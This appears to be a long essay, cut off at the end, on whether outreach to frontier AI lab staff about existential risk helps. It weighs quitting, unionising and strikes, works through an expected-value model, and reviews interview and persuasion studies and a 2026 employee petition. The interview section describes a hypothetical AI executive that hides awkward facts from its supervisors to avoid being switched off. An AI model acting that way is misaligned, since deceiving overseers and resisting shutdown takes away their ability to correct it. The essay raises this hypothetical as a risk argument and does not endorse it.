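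The post *Do you work at an AI lab?* argues that advancing AI capabilities is immoral and asks employees to quit immediately. One commenter disagreed, despite putting the chance that AI will kill everyone at over 50%. The commenter argued that a replacement would probably be almost as good at capabilities research and care far less about the risk. It would be better, in the commenter's view, to stay and be ready for the day when many employees could press their bosses for a pause. The post's author replied that the time for a pause had already come, and suggested a strike or a union.

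Remmelt, in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, argued that even safety researchers should stay away from the labs. Their methods help turn models into products, their findings about dangerous abilities can give colleagues ideas, and managers can move them to other work. Their presence also makes a lab look responsible, which helps it recruit idealistic people and lobby politicians. Remmelt would rather less talented people took the jobs. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that advertises some of these jobs, disagreed and said that even a role outside safety could be the best step for some of its readers.

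A commenter on Remmelt's post made a fuller case for staying. Colleagues tend to come to share beliefs, so a persuasive employee who keeps warning of disaster can change what a whole organisation thinks. An engineer who builds the models may be more convincing than a safety researcher, because people expect safety researchers to worry. The engineer may also see more of what the company is developing, and so have more to report if something goes wrong.

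Remmelt asked why, in that case, nobody had yet blown the whistle. The commenter answered that AI systems at the time could not threaten humanity, so there was nothing to expose. Remmelt thought that waiting for systems that could operate on their own would leave almost no margin for error. An employee who stays to act at the critical moment has to recognise that moment, and the two disagreed about whether it had come.

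A public resignation can influence the people who stay, but the argument about replacements considers only the loss of one worker. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, important colleagues still at the company publicly endorsed his view, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argued that staff objections, backed by occasional resignations, had achieved a remarkable amount for modest effort. He thought this was partly because many people at the companies want to do the right thing, and partly because companies fear that employees will decide they are working for the bad guys. If he is right, the possibility of losing staff can restrain a company even when nobody leaves.

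In autumn 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander criticised "stop unilaterally, raise awareness" (SURA), a strategy in which employees who think their company is recklessly building something that could end the world quit at once and warn the media and governments. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander still supports campaigning for a global pause and objects to people who push mainly or only for SURA. Mowshowitz replied that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs an extremely good reason to continue. He also thought it obvious that quitting while raising the alarm works.

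A middle course is to stay and speak out. Bagiński and Buteau (2025), in *Safety researchers should take public stance*, urged employees who privately think the race to superintelligence is unacceptable to say so publicly and support a ban. They argued that otherwise politicians would never learn how many insiders wanted to stop, and the employees would slowly adjust to their surroundings until they were defending work they had meant to change.

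Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, answered in the comments that he considered a ban politically unrealistic. He thought a public statement would either go unnoticed or annoy colleagues and make senior managers see safety researchers as radical troublemakers. He was more sympathetic to internal memos and discussions. Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book calling for a halt, replied that alignment researchers give the race an excuse to continue. He thought policymakers would be much more likely to take notice if these researchers all resigned together and explained why. Nanda doubted this because many people who train models to follow instructions do not think much about AGI and would stay, and a company could easily present their work to politicians as alignment.

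Another participant, who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, had come to agree with Soares. They had been vaguely afraid to speak publicly, even during a period at OpenAI when being fired would hardly have mattered. They now thought that trying to gain influence quietly does little in the long run and may strengthen the taboo against honesty. An Anthropic employee saw the acceleration caused by their capabilities work as a downside, but thought it worthwhile for Anthropic to have more influence. They would probably quit if many people at other labs felt the same way.

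Much of this dispute depends on how easily a lab can replace someone who leaves. Alexander described good AI researchers in *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* as nearly irreplaceable and worth tens of millions of dollars each. He argued that if a dozen of the best threatened to leave, their company would want to negotiate. He recommended that staff organise while they still have this power, since AI may begin to make them obsolete as soon as 2027.

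If Alexander is right, the worry about replacements applies poorly to top researchers, whose departure would slow a lab down, and much better to ordinary staff in companies that hire thousands of people a year. An ordinary employee who leaves loses their voice inside the company and may barely delay its work. General outreach mostly reaches such staff, so an organiser who takes the worry seriously would encourage them to stay and act together.

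### Slowing only the most cautious lab

Outreach has the most effect where people are willing to listen. If worried staff persuade the most careful lab to slow down and no other lab does, a less careful lab may build dangerous AI first.

Slowing down careful AI labs for too long could let less careful competitors overtake them. In a 2022 post, Larsen and colleagues' best guess was that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and a few others were more than six months ahead of less safety-conscious competitors. With a six-month lead, careful labs could delay for four months to do safety research and still be two months ahead, but an eight-month delay would put them two months behind. Interventions that slow a leading lab are therefore most valuable when the careful labs have a large lead, and Larsen and colleagues wanted people to weigh the benefits against the danger of a faster race before attempting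 them.

Labs that are ahead of outsiders can still compete with each other. The authors expected that if the size of a project mattered greatly, a few very large projects would lead. Slowing only the most cautious of these would then probably do net harm. They preferred measures that affected everyone, such as publishing fewer capabilities advances or making all the labs more concerned about safety. Independent audits could also spread to new companies, because talented researchers might refuse to work for a company that avoided being audited.

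They thought most of the danger came from nobody knowing how to align a powerful system. So they were also willing to accept a lower chance that the developers of the first such system would use a solution, in exchange for a better chance that somebody would find one. Larsen considered this the strongest argument against buying time.

The Irish Times reported in September 2026 that Chinese start-ups had produced competitive models, so American companies might fall behind if they slowed down. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and they feared that agreeing with each other to slow down could break competition law. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside rival labs. Worried employees at one company could not meet that condition on their own, so it is important to raise concern at several labs at once.

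Alexander thought that employees could help to arrange such a slowdown. For example, OpenAI's managers might want to adopt a model design that is harder to monitor, because Anthropic might otherwise do so first. Organised staff at OpenAI could ask their counterparts at Anthropic to join them in refusing to build it, and if both groups agreed, neither company would need to fear the other. Alexander noted that deals between unions attract less scrutiny under competition law than deals between companies, though he admitted that this one might be only borderline legal. Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still build the design, so he saw the agreement mainly as a standard that other companies or governments could adopt.

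Other writers reject the assumption that the careful lab must stay ahead. *A frontier AI company should shut down* questions the common claim that if one lab stopped, someone else would build the same thing. If a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars closed because it thought its product could end the human race, the announcement might change how everyone else behaved. No frontier lab has tried this, so there is no direct evidence of how rivals would respond.

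In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticised a plan for staying ahead that Alexander wanted to keep available. Under this plan, responsible companies build very powerful AI as fast as they can, use their lead to make it safer, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin thought this amounted to the same thing as an openly nationalist race, because in both cases people who believe they are the good guys speed up to beat the bad guys. The objection to slowing only the most cautious lab has a similar weakness, because employees at every leading lab can believe that theirs is the cautious one and so have a reason to keep going.

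## A worked calculation of size and sign

Wentworth doubted that general outreach achieves much per hour, while Shah and Habryka expected most of it to do net harm. A simple formula shows where each doubt applies:

V = n × c × d × (g × B − b × H)

V is the expected value of one hour of outreach. The other symbols mean:

- n: how many people the organiser reaches per hour of work, counting preparation and travel
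- c: the chance that a person they reach changes in a way that lasts
- d: the chance that someone who has changed goes on to affect a real decision
- g: the chance that this effect is good, and B: the benefit if it is
- b: the chance that the effect is bad, and H: the harm if it is

The chances g and b can add up to less than 100%, because a different decision may make no difference in the end.

The numbers n, c and d can be zero but never negative, so the bracket alone determines the sign of V. Outreach does net good if g × B is larger than b × H, and net harm if it is smaller. In either case, n, c and d determine how much, so if outreach is harmful, an organiser who becomes twice as persuasive does twice as much harm.

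B and H can be measured in hours of alignment research, the unit Larsen and colleagues used for the benefit of buying time. Suppose there are 300 alignment researchers, a figure from 2022. A decision that delays dangerous AI by one working day gives them eight more hours each, or 2,400 in total, and one that brings it a working day closer takes away the same amount. This unit leaves out other effects, such as a lab deciding not to release a model that would have caused a disaster.

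### A talk compared with a meeting

The numbers in this example are illustrative guesses.

An organiser arranges a talk for 40 ordinary employees at a lab, which takes 20 hours of work in all, so n is 2. Suppose 5% of the audience change in a lasting way. This is lower than the figures from one series of interviews with AI researchers, in which 51% reported a lasting effect on their beliefs but only 15% reported doing anything new at work, because a talk is probably less persuasive than a one-to-one conversation. Few ordinary employees influence major decisions, so let d be 1%. When one of them does, there is a 40% chance of delaying dangerous AI by a day, a 20% chance of bringing it a day closer, and a 40% chance of no difference.

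Each hour of this work changes 2 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.001 decisions, so changing one decision takes 1,000 hours, or about half a working year. The bracketed term is 0.4 × 2,400 − 0.2 × 2,400 = 480 research hours. An hour of general outreach is therefore worth 0.001 × 480 = 0.48 research hours.

For targeted outreach, the organiser spends 20 hours finding out who controls a particular decision, getting a meeting and preparing for it, so n is 0.05. The decision-maker has heard many such appeals and is wary, so c is 10%. Someone who changes their mind has a 50% chance of affecting the decision, since colleagues may overrule them. With the same bracket, an hour is worth 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 480 = 1.2 research hours, two and a half times as much as general outreach.

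An alignment researcher could instead spend the hour on research, which is worth one research hour on average. In this example, general outreach does some good but is a poor use of an average researcher's time. Defending it as better than nothing would be the epsilon fallacy.

Other people would give up less alignment research. Those without technical training, who could arrange the talks and conversations proposed in *Ways to buy time*, would give up none. Some researchers may also give up little if, as Larsen and colleagues believed, a few people are far more productive than the rest. If 3 of the 300 were each worth 100 ordinary researchers, the average researcher would be worth about two ordinary ones. An ordinary researcher's hour would be worth about 0.5 average research hours, almost the same as an hour of general outreach.

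### Changing one input at a time

The table shows what happens when one input triples or falls to a third. Values are in research hours per hour of outreach.

| Change | General outreach | Targeted outreach | What reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 1.20 | |
| n, c or d is three times as large for general outreach | 1.44 | 1.20 | Ranking |
| n, c or d is a third as large for targeted outreach | 0.48 | 0.40 | Ranking |
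| B is three times as large for both | 2.40 | 6.00 | Nothing |
| B is a third as large for both | −0.16 | −0.40 | Sign and ranking |
| b is three times as large for both | −0.48 | −1.20 | Sign and ranking |
| H is three times as large for both | −0.48 | −1.20 | Sign and ranking |

General outreach overtakes targeted outreach if its n, c or d becomes more than two and a half times as large. That could easily happen with d, because an ordinary employee's chance of affecting a decision might be 3% rather than 1% at a company where small teams make many decisions themselves. The ranking also reverses if reaching each decision-maker takes more than 50 hours instead of 20.

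None of this affects the sign. Outreach does net harm only if the chance of a bad effect exceeds 40%, the harm exceeds two days of lost time, or the benefit falls below half a day. Targeted outreach would then be the worse choice, because it changes more decisions per hour.

The two methods may also have different brackets. An organiser who has studied one decision carefully should be less likely to push it the wrong way. But a powerful person who draws the wrong lesson can do great damage, as Wentworth thought Musk had. If b rises for targeted outreach alone, general outreach becomes the better choice above 32%, and targeted outreach does net harm above 40%.

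The effect of one more hour can also have a different sign from the effect of a whole campaign. Scott Alexander argued that urging worried employees to quit would reduce the chance of a good outcome if governments never agreed on a pause. Mowshowitz accepted that this would be true if everyone followed the advice, but he thought it was unclear whether a few more resignations would help or hurt.

The formula also assumes that failing to persuade someone does no harm. *Ways to buy time* warned that badly prepared outreach could cost advocates the respect of AI researchers. Commenting on the 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Max Clarke argued that a failed attempt to buy time could rule out later cooperation with mainstream machine-learning researchers, whereas failing at alignment research does no more damage than building websites. Another commenter, RobertM, doubted that research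 was so much safer, since many advances in capabilities had come from work begun for the sake of alignment.

If Clarke is right, leaving someone unpersuaded does harm, and this matters much more for general outreach. The talk leaves 1.9 people unpersuaded per hour of work, so an average loss of about 15 minutes of research time for each of them would cancel its whole value. Targeted outreach leaves only 0.045 people unpersuaded per hour, so the loss would have to be nearly 27 research hours for each of them. Alienating an important decision-maker could do that much harm, though.

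### The estimates from 2022

In November 2022 Larsen and colleagues estimated that an hour an alignment researcher spent buying time would gain 1.5 to 5 quality-adjusted research hours. The adjustment matters because they thought a year of research with the help of powerful AI might be worth 5 to 10 times as much as a year in 2022. If each research hour gained in the illustrative example counted five times, an hour of general outreach would gain 2.4 quality-adjusted research hours and an hour of targeted outreach would gain 6.

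Without adjustment, and with 300 researchers, their estimate means that each hour of work delays dangerous AI by 18 seconds to a minute. One person working 2,000 hours a year would therefore delay it by roughly one to four working days. If half of the 300 researchers did this work at the same rate, a year of it would delay dangerous AI by between nine months and two and a half years. At the upper end, the arrival date would move back by more than a year for every year that passed. The estimate is more believable if it describes only the first few people to take up the work, or if most of the gain comes from the adjustment. If each hour gained counts five times, the delay from that year of work shrinks to between two and six months.

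Larsen and colleagues called their estimate conservative because it left out their belief that talent matters more in alignment research than in buying time. They did not publish their calculation, so readers cannot tell whether they subtracted anything for possible harm, though they noted elsewhere in the post that both kinds of work could do net harm. The figure also includes technical work, so readers cannot tell from it how much either kind of outreach is worth.

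Linch's estimate from the same month, 300 alignment researchers against perhaps 30,000 people advancing AI, put buying time at a hundredfold disadvantage. Emrik, a commenter, replied that the number of people advancing AI cancels out. A delay helps all 300 alignment researchers at once, so an average researcher breaks even by delaying AI by 0.3% of an hour, or 12 seconds, for each hour spent on buying time.

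Emrik's break-even point is correct, but the 30,000 people still affect how hard it is to reach. If they all contribute equally, a delay of 12 seconds requires preventing 100 hours of their work, the same as Linch's handicap. In the illustrative example, general outreach takes ten hours to change one person, who would then have to withhold 1,000 hours of capabilities work, about six months' worth, and the lab would have to not replace that work. This is a demanding condition, though some people who quit might meet it.

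Linch also argued that persuasion gets harder as more people have a stake in building AI. Emrik answered that a larger field also contains more people whom a good argument could persuade, but admitted losing track of the probabilities. Clarke thought that only about 30 people were really advancing alignment and 3,000 really advancing capabilities. His estimate keeps the ratio the same but leaves 270 alignment researchers free to influence those 3,000, or one for every 11.

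Linch's calculation leaves out the possibility of harm, the extra value of time gained late, and the ability of a single decision-maker to redirect thousands of people. Emrik was at first thrilled by the argument for buying time, then became much less optimistic about it, but still thought it a high priority to investigate. More recent claims are no more precise. Wiblin, for example, praised the results of pressure on AI companies but did not estimate the return per hour.

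### When action needs a minimum number of people

The formula treats each employee's influence separately, but a strike or joint refusal may achieve nothing until enough people take part, and then succeed all at once.

Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a lab will abandon a dangerous project if at least 100 employees refuse to work on it, and that this would delay dangerous AI by 30 working days, worth 72,000 research hours. Each concerned employee independently has a 50% chance of joining the refusal. One more concerned employee makes a difference only if that person joins and exactly 99 others do too. Adding that person is therefore worth 0.5 × (the chance that exactly 99 others join) × 72,000 research hours.

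| Concerned employees already at the lab | Expected number who join | Chance that the refusal succeeds | Value of one more concerned employee, in research hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 60 | almost 0% | almost 0 |
| 160 | 80 | 0.1% | 25 |
| 200 | 100 | 53% | 2,000 |
| 240 | 120 | 99.6% | 47 |
| 300 | 150 | almost 100% | 0.00004 |

In the earlier example, changing one employee was worth d times the bracket, or 4.8 research hours. With 200 concerned colleagues, changing the same employee is worth about 400 times as much. General outreach changes one employee every ten hours, so an hour of it would be worth about 200 research hours, far more than an hour of targeted outreach. With 120 concerned colleagues, the possibility of a refusal adds almost nothing.

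The 72,000 hours could still be a loss if the refusal only slowed the most cautious lab and let a careless one overtake it. The extra employee would then do the most damage in the cases where the table shows the greatest value.

Organisers seldom know how close they are to the threshold. If an organiser thinks any number of other employees from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely to join, the chance of exactly 99 is 1 in 1,001, and one more concerned employee is worth about 36 research hours. An hour of general outreach is then worth 3.6 research hours, which is still more than targeted outreach. But this holds only if somebody organises a refusal. If the chance of that is only 10%, the 3.6 falls to 0.36. Adding the 0.48 from ordinary influence gives 0.84, and targeted outreach is better again.

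An organiser could also try to make employees who are already worried more willing to act. With 160 worried employees, raising each one's chance of joining from 50% to 62.5% increases the expected number of participants from 80 to 100. The chance of success rises from 0.1% to more than 50%, with no increase in the number of worried employees.

People may be more willing to join when they know how many colleagues agree with them. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI research. One signatory, John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because the statement helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. The Irish Times reported a similar effect when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. One colleague wrote,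 "Jacob took the group chat public," and another said that Coxon had only repeated what they had all been saying. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* described his resignation as a tipping point in how widely people listened to such warnings.

The number who join also depends on what they are asked to do. In the 2025 argument over public statements, Neel Nanda said he would be shocked if more than 50 lab employees publicly asked for every lab, including their own, to be shut down. The petition that got 1,171 signatures in 2026 asked for much less, and signing it was far easier than refusing to work.

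Real thresholds range from two employees to a few thousand. According to *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, US law protects joint action over working conditions by as few as two employees, while an official union needs a majority in a secret ballot. A lone worried employee who wants legal protection therefore needs just one colleague. Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, suggested that a few thousand technical researchers stop work for two weeks to a month to demand progress towards a pause. The strike would need support at all the major American and Chinese companies, and Abu Baker was unsure how hard it would be to get Chinese employees to join. For a strike on that scale, one more recruit at a single American lab would be worth very little until thousands of others were close to joining.

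## Whether conversations change what AI researchers believe and do

The worked calculation relied on a guess about how often outreach has a lasting effect on someone. The best evidence comes from 2022, when Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, interviewed 97 AI researchers and presented arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous. Five to six months later, Gates asked most of them whether the conversation had made a difference.

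### The interviews

According to *Interviews*, a web page about the project, Gates chose 92 of the 97 at random from people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. The other five came through recommendations. They were mostly senior researchers at particular organisations, and Gates thought their opinions about safety would be especially useful.

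Gates invited people at random, but those who accepted were unusual. Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% replied, so filling 92 places must have taken more than 1,800 invitations. The email offered payment and did not mention AI safety, so interest in AI safety was probably not why people accepted. Gates thought the email attracted friendly, sociable people who had time to talk, wanted to help or wanted the money. About two thirds of the interviewees worked only in universities, and 38 were PhD students.

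Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates asked what excited and worried the researchers about AI, and whether AI would ever be able to do every job that people do now. Three quarters said at some point in the interview that it would, but only about a third of those expected it within 50 years.

Gates then gave them two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates asked them to imagine an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Nobody knows how to turn all of this into a mathematical goal. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off. The AI chief executive might notice that its plans fail when people intervene, and so leave awkward facts out of a memo to its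 human supervisors.

Of the 95 people who responded to the first argument, 55 (58%) accepted it. Of the 91 who responded to the second, 55 (60%) accepted it. These counts are generous because they include anyone who called the argument valid at any point. On the first argument, 58 people also called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 said both in the same conversation. One assistant sorted most of the answers into categories, and Gates did not check them all.

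Some responded to the first argument by saying that ordinary development would solve the problem, that testing would catch it, or that humans have badly aligned goals too. The most common objections to the second were that designers would not give a system such a goal, or that people or other AI systems would be watching it.

Gates also asked some of the researchers whether they would work on alignment. Of the 55 who answered, 13 were potentially interested. Nearly all of those wanted to learn more first, or needed a more specific research question or better incentives.

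### What they reported months later

In July 2022 Gates emailed 86 of the 97 interviewees. Gates did not contact the other 11 again because they had already agreed to share their transcripts, which was the first thing the email asked about. Those 11 included the five recommended researchers, so nobody knows whether the interviews had any lasting effect on the senior people Gates had picked out individually.

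Of the 86, 82 replied. Among those who replied, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had caused them to take new actions in their work.

Of those 12, seven had said they would not work on alignment and five had given no answer. Of the 13 who had been potentially interested, 11 replied to the follow-up, and none reported a new action. The groups are so small that this could be chance, but it is a reason not to judge a conversation by how keen the listener sounds at the end.

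A better sign was whether people said during the interview that they had changed their mind about something. Those who did were much more likely to report a lasting effect months later, and nobody who said they had not changed their mind went on to report a new action.

Because the questions were yes-or-no, a "new action" could be anything from reading one paper to changing fields, and a lasting effect on someone's beliefs need not have made them more worried. Among people who had accepted the first argument, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with 60% of everyone else. Some of the second group may have come to understand better why they disagreed.

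Gates also had no comparison group of similar researchers who were not interviewed. Some of the 42 might have changed their views anyway, because of news about AI or conversations with colleagues, and then credited the interview. They also had a reason to answer favorably, since they were replying to the person who had interviewed and paid them. Nobody checked what the 12 had actually done.

The study did not measure whether anyone influenced an employer's decision, so its answers, even if all accurate, don't help estimate d in the worked calculation.

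### Experiments on persuasion

No controlled trial published by December 2026 appears to have tested whether arguments about AI risk persuade staff at frontier AI labs. The most similar studies tested other groups of people.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics. He had emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS. Participants rated nine statements about AI before and after reading one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three passages warned of danger: an extract by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older essay by Bill Joy that dealt mostly with other technologies, and a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, used as the comparison, was a *WIRED* article about preventing the misuse of AI that did not mention AGI or existential risk.

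People became slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Aschenbrenner's account had about as much effect as the magazine article. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per passage if evenly divided, so the experiment could have missed a small or moderate effect.

A larger experiment found that reading can change people's views, at least for a few minutes. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) analysed responses from 815 US residents, who each read one of five packets of articles. Four packets explained AI neutrally, and describing it in human terms made little or no difference to readers' views. The fifth, read by 97 people, warned of catastrophic risks and changed their views substantially. The participants were members of the public, not AI researchers. They answered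 straight after reading, so the experiment cannot show whether the change lasted.

People who already know the arguments may be harder to move. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event where Nate Soares argued that superhuman AI would threaten humanity with extinction and Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, raised objections. Before and after the event, 89 people estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

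| How much they had heard of the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The change in the experts' row comes from only two people changing their answers. The survey had no comparison group, the speaker and the moderator ran it, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if most of the effect comes from hearing the arguments for the first time.

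A lab could run a better test on its own staff. It could invite half its teams to a session on existential risk immediately and the other half six months later, and in the meantime compare how often each half reported worrying test results. It would need to assign whole teams rather than individuals, because otherwise people still waiting for their session would hear the arguments from colleagues who had already attended. Larsen hoped for this kind of spread, but it would make the session look less effective than it was.

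### From conference authors to lab staff

The researchers Gates interviewed differ from the staff of a frontier lab in 2026. Some of the differences suggest that conversations would influence lab staff more, and others suggest they would influence them less. Only 28 of the 97 researchers worked in industry even part of the time. More than half of those 28 were at companies with over 50,000 employees, and four were at companies with 200 to 500, roughly OpenAI's size at the time.

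In early 2022, 76% of the interviewees had heard of AI safety but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Someone at a frontier lab today has probably heard of both many times, so another conversation is likely to change their beliefs less. They may also have a salary and shares that depend on the company's success, whereas a professor could agree with Gates at no financial cost.

On the other hand, many of the 2022 interviewees dismissed the danger because they thought AGI was very distant or impossible. Someone whose job is to build it is less likely to think so. Lab staff can also do more if they change their minds. An academic who became worried could mostly change just their own research, while an engineer at a lab might be present when a team decides whether a model is ready. The 51% and 15% figures therefore may not apply to lab staff, and the 51% is more likely to be too high than too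 low.

### What researchers find persuasive

People worried about existential risk often admire different texts from the ones other AI researchers like. In *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, Gates and Burns (2022) asked 28 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences to rate several introductions to AI safety on how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. A series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, came first. Essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, which Gates and Burns thought were great, came last.

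The researchers wanted experimental evidence and wanted to hear from other AI researchers. They disliked philosophical arguments, speculation and an emphasis on fear. Some readers of the results suspected that the researchers were judging the authors' status instead, and one suggested repeating the study with the authors' names swapped. Gates agreed that status seemed important but did not expect to have the resources to test this.

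People can also rate a text highly without changing their minds. One commenter pointed out that Steinhardt's posts made no explicit claim about existential risk and barely mentioned alignment. The commenter guessed that a typical researcher would read them and carry on as before. Another was alarmed by the idea of choosing arguments for how well they persuade instead of whether they are true. Rohin Shah has a similar worry about people being won over by flawed reasoning.

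Hobbhahn (2022), in *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, gave similar advice after between 100 and 200 conversations, from short chats to long discussions. Academics took him less seriously when he opened with existential risk, and were more interested when he began with a technical problem, such as how to work out what is happening inside a neural network. Many of the conversations that began this way reached existential risk after about half an hour. Academics also tended to take papers seriously and ignore blog posts.

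But Hobbhahn found that even people who thought AI safety was a really big problem, and knew how they could contribute, rarely changed what they did. PhD students worried about publishing, and many preferred to describe their existing work as safety research. He later spoke mainly to lawmakers, journalists and members of civil society, who were more receptive, but he guessed that fewer than 10% took any meaningful action. That is not far from Gates's 15%, and both figures are much lower than the share of people who found the arguments reasonable.

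Hobbhahn's and Gates's findings on seniority differ. Hobbhahn found postdocs and professors the most dismissive, though he had met only a few. In Gates's interviews, people who accepted the arguments tended to come from higher-ranked universities and be cited more often, while age made little difference. Neither result is strong, but together they give an organiser no good reason to assume that a lab's senior researchers can't be persuaded.

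Starting a conversation with a technical problem is also risky, because an engineer may leave interested in neural networks without understanding why a model that passes its tests could still be dangerous.

### Whether sceptics simply do not know the arguments

Field's survey also asked experts how well they knew the main ideas in AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. 63% of the experts had never heard of it or knew only the name. Less concerned experts tended to know less about such ideas, and Field suggested that their scepticism might come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement.

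If he is right, patient explanation should work well, but his evidence is limited. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation may also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. About a tenth of the sample were AI safety researchers, who know the terms and worry about the risk as part of their job.

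Knowing the vocabulary is also a poor test of understanding. Most of the experts did not know the term, but 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, which is much the same idea.

Field thought the deeper disagreement was between two pictures of AI. Some experts see future systems as tools that have no goals of their own and that people can always switch off, while others expect something more like a new species. Experts' pictures of AI were also related to how soon they wanted AGI. If disagreements are this basic, a short talk may have little effect even on someone who understands all of it.

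His results also show that a statement of concern can mean little. In the survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, so an organiser can't assume that everyone in the 77% is an ally.

### Arkose

Gates later founded Arkose, a non-profit that held similar conversations on a larger scale. Between December 2023 and June 2025, Arkose spoke to 311 machine-learning professionals, mostly mid-career. The calls lasted 37 minutes on average, and 96% of people had only one. Staff explained the risks, suggested safety research close to the person's own field, and told them about jobs and grants. Arkose wanted to bring people into safety research, so its results are weak evidence about whether worried lab employees would press their companies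 to be careful.

About half of the participants gave feedback immediately after the call, and 78% of those said it had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. If the call had no effect on anyone who gave no feedback, the share of all participants was about 41%. In an earlier funding application, Arkose reported that the most common acceleration was one to three months.

There is less evidence about what people did later. When Arkose wrote that application, it had held 223 calls but received only 12 replies to a form it sent six months after each call. Five people had applied for new jobs because of the call, and three had done research they would not otherwise have done. Arkose acknowledged that a few people had found its calls actively unhelpful.

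Arkose did publish its costs. It needed about $25,000 a month and expected to spend around $1,000 per call over the following year. Its earlier calls seem to have cost more. Arkose had received $693,000 in two grants since mid-2023, or about $2,200 for each of the 311 calls if it spent all the money, but the grants also paid for a website with reading lists and a database of researchers.

Finding people to talk to was a large part of Arkose's work. Staff invited 200 to 500 people a week, and 2.3% responded. The rate had fallen from 2.9% to 1.7% after Victoria Brook replaced Gates as director. Arkose thought this was partly because it had already contacted the most promising people, and partly because Brook worked in a time zone inconvenient for Americans. A lab employee who talks to colleagues over lunch avoids most of the effort an outsider would spend finding them.

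In May 2025 Arkose appealed for $200,000 to continue for another year, and said several funders had told it that it almost met their standard. It did not raise the money and closed the following month. Funders had given its staff little feedback, and often none, but the staff guessed that one concern might have been that a bad conversation could put a senior researcher off AI safety. The funders did not publish their reasons, and Arkose had kept part of its own analysis private, so the funders' refusal is only weak evidence that the calls were not worth the cost.

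## How concerned lab staff already are

Talking about existential risk with an employee who is already worried adds little, so the value of outreach depends on how worried a lab's staff are to begin with. No published survey appears to have asked a random sample of frontier lab staff how likely they think a catastrophe is. The largest measure of their opinion is *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that employees of several AI companies published on 28 July 2026.

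### The statement and its signatories

The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Society might need time to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody can yet slow everyone at once. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

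*Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list on the code-sharing site GitHub, shows that 1,134 people had signed on the day of publication, 267 of them anonymously. All but 18 of the signatories worked for four companies.

| Employer | Signatories on 28 July | Staff | Rough share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 5,300 (September 2026) | 10% |
| OpenAI | 330 | about 4,500 (July 2026) | 7% |
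| Google | 191 | 5,600 to 7,000 at Google DeepMind | 3% |
| Meta | 62 | tens of thousands, company-wide | well under 1% |

Anthropic's share was probably a little higher than the table shows. The company was growing so fast that it may have had only about 4,500 employees in late July, which would make the share 12%. Google DeepMind's share was probably a little lower, because some of the Google signatories worked in other parts of Google, such as its cloud business.

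The total had risen to 1,224 by the next day, when Mowshowitz wrote about the statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The software developer Simon Willison later gave it as 1,324.

The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its chief science officer. Hundreds of engineers and researchers also signed, as did recruiters, sales staff, a labour economist and a lawyer. Rohin Shah and Neel Nanda signed too, despite Shah's doubts about wide-scale outreach and Nanda's about public statements.

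### What a signature does and does not reveal

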